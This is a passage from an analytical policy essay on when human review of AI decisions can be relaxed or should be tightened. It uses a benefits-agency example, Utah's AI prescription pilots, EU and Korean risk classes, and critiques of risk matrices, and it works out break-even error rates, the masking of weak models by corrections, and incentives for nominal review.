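| 250 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.75% | 1.5% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.30% | 0.60% |

These limits apply to the average over all cases, which can hide large differences between drug classes. The renewal list sorts drugs into nine classes, so 250 patients would average about 28 per class. Finding no errors in 28 cases is compatible with an error rate of 10%. The agreement refers to the first 250 patients, but Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports a stricter arrangement, in which physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. That would provide much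 better evidence about the blood thinners.

Whether 500 clean cases are enough depends on what an error costs. Review stops being worthwhile below the break-even error probability, cost of a review ÷ (catch rate × error cost). After *n* reviews without an error, the error probability is probably below 3 ÷ (*n* × catch rate). Setting the two equal gives a simple rule:

clean cases needed = 3 × error cost ÷ cost of a review.

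The number of clean cases needed before dropping review does not depend on the share of errors reviewers catch, because worse reviewers make a clean run less informative and further review less valuable, and the two effects cancel out. At 10 euros per review, the benefits agency would need 150 clean cases if a wrongful refusal costs 500 euros, 600 if it costs 2,000, and 15,000 if it costs 50,000. But if its reviewers catch only 20% of errors, as many as 10% of refusals could be wrong after 150 apparently clean cases. The agency should then improve its reviews before considering dropping them.

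Neither pilot's early stages are nearly long enough to detect rare, severe harm. If one prescription in 10,000 does severe harm, there is a 95% chance that none of the first 500 patients will experience it. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without severe harm, even with reviewers who missed nothing. Protection against such errors has to come mostly from other safeguards, such as a short list of permitted drugs or a fixed rule that sends certain patients to a doctor. The acne pilot's restriction to topical treatments probably protects patients more than its first 100 reviews do.

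Requiring a run of reviews with no errors found can also keep a good system under review unnecessarily. The agency's routine refusals are wrong 1% of the time, well below the break-even of 2.5%, yet there is only a 30% chance that reviewers would find no errors in 150 cases. A fairer test would be to review 500 cases and relax review if reviewers find four errors or fewer. A system at break-even would pass about 3% of the time, while one with a 1% error rate would pass 63% of the time.

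The agency should set the test in advance and count every attempt. A model that is wrong 3% of the time has a 5% chance of making no errors in a test of 100 decisions. If it takes three such tests, the chance that it gets through at least one without an error rises to 14%.

### When corrected results hide a weak model

An organisation could look at the wrong results when it decides whether to relax review. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls the problem *masking*. If reviewers check every output, the accuracy of what the organisation delivers is

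raw accuracy + (1 − raw accuracy) × catch rate.

In Azevedo's example, the raw accuracy is 66.7% and reviewers catch 70% of the errors, so delivered accuracy is 66.7% + 33.3% × 70%, or about 90%. Without reviewers, the error rate would rise from about 10% to 33%, but a manager who saw only the 90% might conclude that the system no longer needed much review.

(The 66.7% is itself a cautious estimate. The agent in the example is really right 80% of the time, but the model gradually discounts old records and treats missing evidence as a lack of skill.)

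By correcting errors, review also hides declines in the system's own accuracy. If accuracy before review fell from 66.7% to 50%, accuracy after review would fall only from 90% to 85%. The benefits agency has the same problem with its doubtful refusals, 70% of which are right before review and 94% afterwards.

Azevedo therefore argues that a system's authority should depend on its uncorrected performance. To measure that, the organisation has to record what the AI proposed before anyone changed it. Counting corrections alone understates the error rate. In the example, reviewers would correct only 23.3% of outputs although 33.3% were wrong. Dividing the correction rate by the catch rate gives the true error rate, provided that reviewers don't change correct outputs. Utah's agreement rate between AI and physician also measures uncorrected performance, but it will overstate that performance if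 physicians see the AI's answer first and tend to go along with it.

The same reasoning shows how far review can be relaxed. To keep delivered accuracy at a target level, the share of outputs that reviewers check, if chosen at random, must be at least

(target − raw accuracy) ÷ ((1 − raw accuracy) × catch rate).

For a target of 80% in the example, that is 57%.

Azevedo also estimates how long a system can run before people need to intervene, by dividing its margin above the required quality by the speed at which quality declines. If the agency's routine error rate rose from 1% by 0.1 percentage points a week, it would reach the break-even rate of 2.5% after 15 weeks, so a full re-examination once a year would be too late.

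Azevedo establishes some of these results more firmly than others. The masking formula follows from the paper's definitions and assumptions. Azevedo also proves that a given review budget limits how reliably a chain of AI systems can work, but the proof covers only review that picks cases at random at a fixed rate and records each choice. The formulas for the time until intervention and the effect of complicated workflows are approximations. The finding that relying on corrected accuracy gives systems 36% too much authority comes only from simulations, which used the same assumptions as the theory. No real organisation has tested the framework, and it assumes that reviewers have a fixed catch rate, which real reviewers don't. Even without the simulations, though, the arithmetic is enough to justify keeping uncorrected records.

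### Learning where human labels help most

An organisation needs human judgements to measure how well an AI system performs without correction, and if it has several systems, it has to divide those judgements among them. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies this problem for a firm that uses a language model to predict answers to survey questions. The firm also pays people to answer some of the questions and uses their answers, called *labels*, to correct the model's estimates.

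A question is *difficult* in their sense if human answers still vary a lot after the firm has made the best use of the AI's predictions. If the firm knew each question's difficulty, it should collect labels in proportion to

√(importance × difficulty ÷ cost of a label).

In a survey of 68 questions, difficulty ranged from 0.024 to 0.239. If the questions are equally important and cost the same to label, the hardest should therefore get about three times as many labels as the easiest.

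The firm doesn't know at the start how difficult each question is, so the method estimates this as it spends the budget. For each question, it calculates how useful another label could plausibly be, then buys the label with the highest value per unit of cost. When a question has few labels, the method uses a more generous estimate of that value so that it doesn't abandon the question too early. Each new label improves the estimate for that question and gives more information about its difficulty.

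In synthetic tests, the method matched the accuracy of an equal split while using up to 22.7% fewer labels. On the real survey, with more than 2,000 respondents, it saved up to 4.5%. Ye and colleagues also prove that, as the budget grows, one version of the method does almost as well as if the firm had known the difficulties from the start. The advantage is largest when questions differ a lot in importance, cost and difficulty. An organisation with fairly similar tasks can divide its labels equally and lose little.

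A benefits agency could use this approach to divide its audits among types of claim. But the method estimates averages and does not choose which individual refusals to correct. It also assumes that the distribution of answers to each question stays the same. If the agency cut back its audits of housing claims because the AI handled them well, it would be slow to notice if the AI got worse at them. It should keep a minimum number of random audits for every type of claim, including cases its threshold would otherwise leave unread.

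### Triggers for tightening review

An agency should write down what will make it tighten review before it relaxes anything, because it will be harder to agree on this once the savings are in the budget. Several events justify it:

- *A new model or new instructions.* The clean run belonged to the old version, and a newer model isn't always better calibrated. The agency can first run the new version on old files with known answers, then restart full review for as many cases as the error cost requires.
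- *A new population or type of case.* Evidence about salaried claimants says little about the self-employed, and evidence about acne creams says little about blood thinners. Only the new cases need tighter review.
- *A change in the rules.* If eligibility criteria change, the same file may need a different answer.
- *Drift.* The error rate in random samples rises above a limit set in advance, such as six errors found in 300 routine refusals. More complaints, appeals or referrals can give an earlier warning. The renewal pilot counts how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician.
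- *A serious incident.* One case can be strong evidence. If severe errors really occurred once in 10,000 decisions, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing any in the first 500.
- *A change in the reviewers.* If the catch rate falls, fewer corrections may look like a better model.

After an incident, it makes more sense for an agency to review all cases of the kind that went wrong until someone finds the cause than to review everything forever. It also makes sense to state which results would end the extra review. Under ISO 2859, for example, tightened inspection ends after five consecutive lots are accepted.

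### Relaxing too early and never relaxing

If an error costs 500 euros, the agency loses 4,200 euros a day either by reviewing all routine refusals when 1% are wrong or by reviewing none when 4% are wrong. But one mistake may last much longer than the other. An agency that never relaxes review won't find out that it could have, and will lose about a million euros a year. If it relaxes review too early but audits 20 random cases a day, it will probably notice within 15 working days, after losing about 61,000 euros. On financial grounds alone, it should relax review even if it thinks the two error rates are equally likely.

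That figure leaves out who is harmed. During those 15 days, about 330 people would wrongly lose benefits that reviewers would have restored, and many of them would never hear about the audit. The calculation also depends on being able to undo most of the harm afterwards, which is partly true for benefit refusals. But detecting a wrong dose of a blood thinner within three weeks doesn't help a patient who has already bled to death, so the case for keeping a physician's approval is much stronger there.

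Keeping every review can also harm patients. In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic says that all but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. A doctor who approves routine renewals has less time for other patients, and someone who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug that works. The company has an obvious interest in this argument, but it is still fair. A regulator who ignored the harm from review could keep asking for another thousand error-free cases indefinitely.

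Doctronic gains when review is relaxed, which is a reason not to leave the evidence to the company. In the renewal pilot, it supplies the monthly reports, and pharmacists refer doubtful renewals to its own physicians. On the day the acne pilot began, the Utah Department of Commerce announced in *Commerce News & Announcements* that the state was bringing in third-party evaluators for its AI pilots. An outside evaluator could audit a random sample and plant errors, and would gain nothing from relaxed review.

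Relaxing review is also reversible only if the organisation can get enough reviewers to tighten it again. To review every routine refusal again, the agency would need 29 more reviewers, each handling 24 cases a day, and it can't hire and train them in a week. If it has let those people go, it should plan to stop issuing automated routine refusals when an audit finds a problem, until it has found the cause.

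## Are fixed risk classes or case-by-case thresholds the better rule?

An agency that adjusts review as results change has to keep auditing refusals, testing reviewers and revising its estimate of the cost of an error. Fixed risk classes avoid most of that work because a legislature or regulator has already decided which systems need oversight. Case-by-case thresholds use the same reviewers more effectively if the numbers behind them are right. The choice depends mostly on how wrong those numbers could be and who supplies them.

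### The case for classes

A case-by-case threshold depends on the cost assigned to an error, and the benefits agency would normally set that cost itself. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs 500 euros, but the agency counts only the 100 euros it spends on handling an appeal. Its break-even error probability rises from 2.5% to 12.5%, so it reviews only the 50 doubtful refusals. If it counts 40 euros, the break-even rises to about 31% and it reviews nothing. The agency could publish its formula with any of these figures and look equally rational. If the law requires a person to check every benefit refusal, the agency can't avoid review by undervaluing claimants' losses.

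People can also find out in advance what a class requires. A supplier can budget for the duties, and a claimants' group can object before the first refusal. A judge can establish fairly easily whether a system assesses eligibility for benefits, but would find it much harder to establish whether one refusal had a 2% or a 3% chance of being wrong. To contest that figure, a claimant would need data on hundreds of similar claims, which the agency holds.

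Fixed classes also treat similar cases alike. If two refusals have error probabilities of 2.4% and 2.6%, a threshold of 2.5% sends only one of them to a reviewer. But claimants who get the same review can still face different risks of a wrongful refusal. If caseworkers review everything, 0.2% of routine cases end in a wrongful refusal, compared with 1% of the less clear cases and 6% of the doubtful ones. Under the threshold, the figures are 1%, 1% and 6%. Someone who cares more about outcomes than procedure might well consider the threshold more equal.

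### The case for thresholds

If the agency reviews everything, the routine refusals take 70% of its reviewers' time and yield 20% of the corrections. With a threshold, the agency can spend that time on the cases where reviewers find most of the errors, or on other work.

Thresholds also respond quickly when a model improves. If a new version cuts the error probability of the less clear refusals from 5% to 2%, the agency can stop reviewing them as soon as it has confirmed the figure, and gains 500 euros a day. Changing a class takes much longer. The European Commission describes an annual review of the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, after which it can add, amend or remove uses through secondary legislation, subject to conditions. One advantage of the delay is that a supplier can't escape its duties by releasing a version that is more confident but no more accurate.

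Risk classes depend on how a system is described, so systems that can cause similar harm may be put in different classes. The European Commission would count a system that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not one that scores the owner of a small unincorporated business using only business data. That owner could lose as much from a wrongful rejection as an employee who wants a car loan. A cost calculation would compare the two losses directly.

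### Cox's critique of risk matrices

Many organisations assign risk ratings with a *risk matrix*, a table with likelihood on one axis, severity on the other, and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox published a well-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*

Cox first objects that a matrix gives very different risks the same rating. For example, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives sample bands of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year for likelihood, and 1 to 10 deaths or the equivalent in injuries for severity. In the cell where these bands meet, the worst hazard has 100 times the expected harm of the mildest.

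Cox also shows that a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example of two fuel leaks. The first loses an ounce five times an hour, and the second loses 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the first would be rated medium and the second high, even though the first loses about 52 pounds a week, five times as much as the second.

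The problem is worst when severe hazards are also rare. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain Cox's demonstration. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix divides each at 0.5. A hazard that is low on both scales gets a low rating, and one that is high on only one scale gets a medium rating. Now suppose that the likelihood and severity of every hazard add up to 0.75:

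| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| B | 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |

Hazard B has more than twice the expected harm of A but gets the lower rating. With these numbers, every medium hazard has a lower expected harm than every low one. A manager who followed the matrix would therefore misorder every pair of one medium and one low hazard, which is worse than tossing a coin and getting about half of them right.

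Better cell ratings can reduce these mistakes but can't remove them, because hazards with equal expected harm lie along a curve while the edges of the cells are straight. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that only one pattern of three ratings in a three-by-three table meets three modest requirements. Top-rated hazards must always have a higher expected harm than bottom-rated ones, small increases must not move a hazard straight from the bottom rating to the top, and equal risks must get equal ratings at the extremes. The pattern rates the whole left column and bottom row low, and only the top right cell high.

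Even that pattern gives a low rating to an event that is certain to happen and has a severity of 0.33, and a medium rating to one with a likelihood and severity of 0.34 each, although the first event has nearly three times the expected harm.

The AI Act lists uses instead of multiplying likelihood by severity, so Cox's theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but the same problems can arise. In the invented agency, where an error costs between 200 and 2,000 euros, the expected harm of a single refusal ranges from 2 to 600 euros, yet every refusal is in the same class. Classes can also rank decisions wrongly. A carefully tested benefits system that is wrong in 0.1% of cases, at 2,000 euros an error, has an expected harm of 2 euros per decision. An online shop's chatbot that is wrong about refunds in 10% of cases, at 50 euros an error, has an expected harm of 5 euros, but the AI Act would not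 require human oversight of it.

### Replies to Cox

Cox's worst case may be less common in practice than in theory. Vatanpour and colleagues used Canadian data to test a risk matrix on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Likelihood and severity were negatively correlated (−0.81), and the infections rated low differed a thousandfold in expected harm. But the matrix never rated a real infection above one with greater expected harm. Such errors appeared only when the researchers added invented data points that fitted the same trend. They conclude that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

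Some of the flaws can also be fixed. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, redesign the tables that weather services use to decide on warnings. In one flawed version, a forecast that gives a 9% chance each to moderate, severe and extreme rain triggers no warning, because each chance is below 10%, but a forecast with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse does trigger one. They instead use the chance of moderate rain *or worse*, which is 27% in the first forecast. They also give every category a numerical boundary, so that two forecasters with the same probabilities issue the same warning.

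Eight to Late defends risk matrices for ordinary projects on the grounds that a simple table can be good enough when a full analysis would cost more than it is worth. In the comments on that article, an engineer on a crewed spaceflight programme describes a more expensive version, in which specialists define five levels on each axis in engineering terms and a board gathers data on every risk.

*The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) makes a different criticism: a matrix leaves out how much the decision-maker minds each outcome. In its earthquake example, the same forecast of costs is a significant risk to someone who regards a cost of 20 as normal and an insignificant one to someone who regards 28 as normal. This is a fair criticism of a manager's own planning tool, but much of the purpose of a law that protects claimants is to leave out the agency's preferences.

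Legislators also have a reason to keep a system in its risk class after its errors become rare. A benefits system may be wrong in only 0.1% of cases because the rules for its class required the provider to test it. If legislators removed systems from the class whenever their errors became rare, they would remove the requirement that made them rare. Expected harm after regulation therefore doesn't reliably show which systems need regulating, though it works well for choosing which of their decisions a person should read.

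### When it pays to write the rule in advance

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) compares the costs of two kinds of legal command. Lawmakers set the content of a *rule* before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, while a court or regulator settles the content of a *standard* afterwards, for example by deciding whether someone drove at a reasonable speed. Kaplow points out that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

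Fixed rules suit situations that come up often. Suppose a proper study of the harm from wrongful refusals costs 200,000 euros. If 60 agencies each need one to work out what "commensurate" oversight means, they will spend 12 million euros on much the same question. A ministry could pay for one study and publish the answer. For an unusual system that only one agency uses, the ministry would save nothing by writing a rule in advance.

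Kaplow also separates the timing of a command from its complexity, so the choice between classes and thresholds is less stark. "Review every benefit refusal" is a simple rule. "Review a refusal if its error probability is above 2.5%" is more complicated, but it is still a rule if the legislature publishes it beforehand. The EU's high-risk class combines a rule about who must provide oversight with a standard for how much. A published threshold could therefore share some of the advantages of classes, such as no longer letting the agency decide for itself how much weight to give an error.

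A threshold still costs more to apply because it needs calibrated probabilities. At an error cost of 500 euros, the agency gains 4.20 euros per refusal by using a threshold instead of reviewing every refusal. If keeping the probabilities calibrated costs 100,000 euros a year, the threshold pays for itself above about 24,000 refusals a year, and the agency issues 250,000. A small town that issues 500 would gain only 2,100 euros a year, so it should probably have someone review every refusal.

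Standards have an advantage that Kaplow's comparison of information costs leaves out. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) considers a regulator who doesn't know each firm's compliance costs. Under a standard, firms act first, and the regulator can learn from what they do before deciding what to require. This chance to learn is most valuable when costs are very uncertain and firms can adjust cheaply afterwards.

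Under case-by-case thresholds, a large firm could act strategically to keep its own requirement low. In an example from Kotowski and colleagues, a dominant bank keeps its capital low because it knows the regulator won't insist on more once raising it has become expensive. A large agency could do the same with "commensurate" oversight by launching a system with ten reviewers and then arguing that hiring thirty more would take years. Kotowski and colleagues show that this tactic doesn't work against fixed rules. A regulator can learn more safely from the behaviour of many small deployers, because none of them can influence the requirement much.

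### The two rules in the benefits agency

Suppose one law puts the agency's system in a class where a person must review every refusal, as at the higher levels of Canada's scheme. Another law lets the agency choose a threshold, and the agency bases it on an error cost of 500 euros. The agency then reviews the 300 doubtful and less clear refusals, even if an error actually costs more or less than that.

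| True cost of a wrongful refusal | Review everything: net gain a day | Threshold set for 500 euros: net gain a day | Threshold set for the true cost: net gain a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 euros | −4,480 euros | 1,400 euros | 1,900 euros |
| 500 euros | 3,800 euros | 8,000 euros | 8,000 euros |
| 1,100 euros | 20,360 euros | 21,200 euros | 21,200 euros |
| 1,250 euros | 24,500 euros | 24,500 euros | 24,500 euros |
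| 2,000 euros | 45,200 euros | 41,000 euros | 45,200 euros |

A case-by-case threshold can do worse than a fixed class if it relies on the wrong error cost. If an error costs 500 euros, as the agency assumes, the threshold gains more than twice as much as reviewing everything. If an error costs 2,000 euros, reviewing everything gains 4,200 euros a day more than the threshold. The two rules gain the same amount at 1,250 euros, the error cost at which routine reviews begin to pay for themselves.

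If an error is equally likely to cost 200 or 2,000 euros, the agency's mean estimate is 1,100 euros. At that cost, the case-by-case threshold beats fixed risk classes by only 840 euros a day. This advantage is small for a rule that also requires calibrated probabilities, and a small chance of a very large harm would be enough to reverse it.

In this table, a threshold set for the true cost is never worse than the class, so the threshold's weakness is that the cost estimate may be wrong. The agency could correct a wrong estimate, but under the class it would have to keep reviewing every decision even if it learned that an error cost 200 euros.

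Two assumptions make the class look better than it may be. The first is that legislators chose the right class, and a mistake there can cost much more than using the wrong price. If they had chosen a class that requires no review of individual decisions, the net gain would be zero in every row, and at 2,000 euros the agency would give up 45,200 euros a day.

The other assumption is that the agency gets more reviewers when it has to review every refusal. Review under the threshold takes 100 hours a day. If the agency had to review all 1,000 refusals in that time, each would get six minutes instead of twenty. Reviewers would then have to catch 64% of the errors to correct as many as they do under the threshold. If they caught 30%, they would correct about 10 errors a day instead of 22, and the fixed class would do worse than the threshold at every error cost.

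### Who gains from nominal review?

Critics plausibly argue that fixed risk classes create poor incentives whether or not human involvement lowers a system's class. If it does, firms gain by adding reviewers who check very little. Otherwise, firms get no classification benefit from adding reviewers who check properly.

Suppose a Korean lender makes 1,000 AI-supported decisions a day, and staying out of the high-impact category saves it 300,000 euros a year in paperwork and testing. At the benefits agency's rates, reviewing each decision for one minute would cost 125,000 euros a year, and reviewing each for twenty minutes would cost 2.5 million. A lender that considered only its classification would pay for the one-minute reviews if it thought the regulator would accept them. Otherwise, it would accept the high-impact classification, because the twenty-minute reviews would cost far more than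 they saved. Avoiding the classification therefore gives the lender too little reason to pay for real review of every decision, even when the regulator can recognise such review.

On paper, Korea's guideline addresses nominal review by making people's actual involvement a factor in the assessment. At a November seminar that Kim reported on, the lawyer Kang Ji-won called for clearer criteria for judging how much an AI score influenced a decision. But operators make the first assessment themselves, and a lender that exaggerates its reviewers' role probably risks little while fines are suspended.

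Influence is also the wrong thing to measure if the aim is to catch errors. If the benefits agency's caseworkers reversed 10% of refusals at random, they would clearly influence outcomes. But only three or four of the 100 refusals they reversed each day would be wrongful, and more than 30 wrongful refusals would still go out.

Kang also described a way to avoid the duties without using human reviewers. A lender that builds its own AI could argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI, so the Act doesn't apply to it. Kang wants the law to rule out this interpretation.

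The criticism of the EU is mostly right for systems that propose decisions. The exemption for systems that compare a completed human assessment with past decisions, though, gives providers a reason to design tools that check officials' decisions instead of proposing them, which may be a better design. But the provider claims the exemption before release and doesn't employ the reviewers who will use the tool. Officials who are short of time could enter a hasty assessment just to see what the tool flags, and then accept the result.

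The EU's approach also leaves deployers with another incentive to review in name only. Once a system is in the high-risk class, its deployer must provide oversight, and the cheapest way to appear to comply is to have someone approve everything. In both jurisdictions, then, much depends on whether anyone measures the share of errors that reviewers catch. A deployer may have its own reasons to review properly, such as avoiding appeals and lawsuits, but only to the extent that it bears their costs.

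### Combining a class with a threshold

A law could use the risk class to set a minimum level of review and let the agency allocate its remaining reviews by expected saving. Some proposals that look purely class-based already include something similar. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches higher-risk systems with human involvement in decisions and low-risk ones with supervision from a distance. In one of its low-risk examples, software handles reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials by itself, but refers a case to a person if its seriousness or cause is uncertain. An individual case can therefore override the default for its class.

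Kim reports similar ideas from Korea. According to Kang, some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" group for services that fall outside the legal category but could still harm consumers. Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service would separate actions that need a person's approval beforehand from those an AI agent may take alone. Approving every step would remove much of the benefit of using an agent, and checking only at the end could be too late.

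A minimum share of reviewed cases is useful only if the law also specifies how to choose them. If the law required the agency to review 30% of its refusals, the agency could choose 300 routine ones, which are quick to review and rarely cause arguments. Its reviewers would then correct 2.4 errors a day instead of 22.

A minimum *price* is harder to evade. If the legislature required agencies to value a wrongful refusal at 500 euros or more, the benefits agency could no longer use 40. But it could still understate the probability of error. If its system reported 2% instead of 5% for the less clear refusals, they would fall below the threshold and nobody would read them. Someone independent would have to check those probabilities against a random sample. Taggart and Wilke offer a useful scoring method for this, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their honest probabilities.

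The law could also set a minimum result. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, published by the US think tank ITIF before the Korean law took effect, calls that law's duties blunt and heavy on process. It proposes that each ministry set measurable outcomes for AI in its own sector and that a national standards institute design the tests.

The required outcome for the benefits agency might be that no more than 1.5% of the refusals it issues are wrong. It would meet that limit by reviewing the right 300 cases, which would leave about 1.3% wrong. If its reviewers caught only 40% of errors, 2.4% would be wrong, so nominal review would not be enough to comply. But an auditor would need to re-examine about 2,000 refusals to reliably distinguish an error rate of 1.3% from one of 2.4%.

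Random checks below the threshold are cheap to add. If the agency also had to review a random 10% of its routine refusals, its net gain would fall from 8,000 to 7,580 euros a day if an error cost 500 euros, and rise from 41,000 to 41,420 if an error cost 2,000. The checks wouldn't make up for a badly wrong price for errors, but they would show whether the routine refusals were still as reliable as the agency believed.

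| Scheme | Response to higher stakes | Response to model uncertainty | Response to a shortage of reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed class | None unless the whole system changes class | None | The duty stays the same; each review gets shorter unless the agency hires or slows the system down |
| Cost threshold | The break-even error probability falls, so people see more cases | More cases go to people, if the estimates are calibrated | The agency reviews the cases with the largest expected savings and skips the rest |
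| Class minimum plus cost rule | The law can raise the minimum price, and costlier cases move up the queue | More cases go to people, and random checks find errors the model doesn't flag | The minimum stays in place; the agency ranks the remaining cases or automates fewer decisions |

The main risk in a mixed design is that agencies will do only the minimum review the law requires. A finance department that has to cut spending will ask which reviews are required, and these may not include reviews of the less clear refusals. A minimum price protects against this better than a minimum number of reviews, because it obliges the agency to do every review that is worth its cost at that price. An agency without enough staff to do so would be breaking the law, and could cite that when asking for a larger budget.
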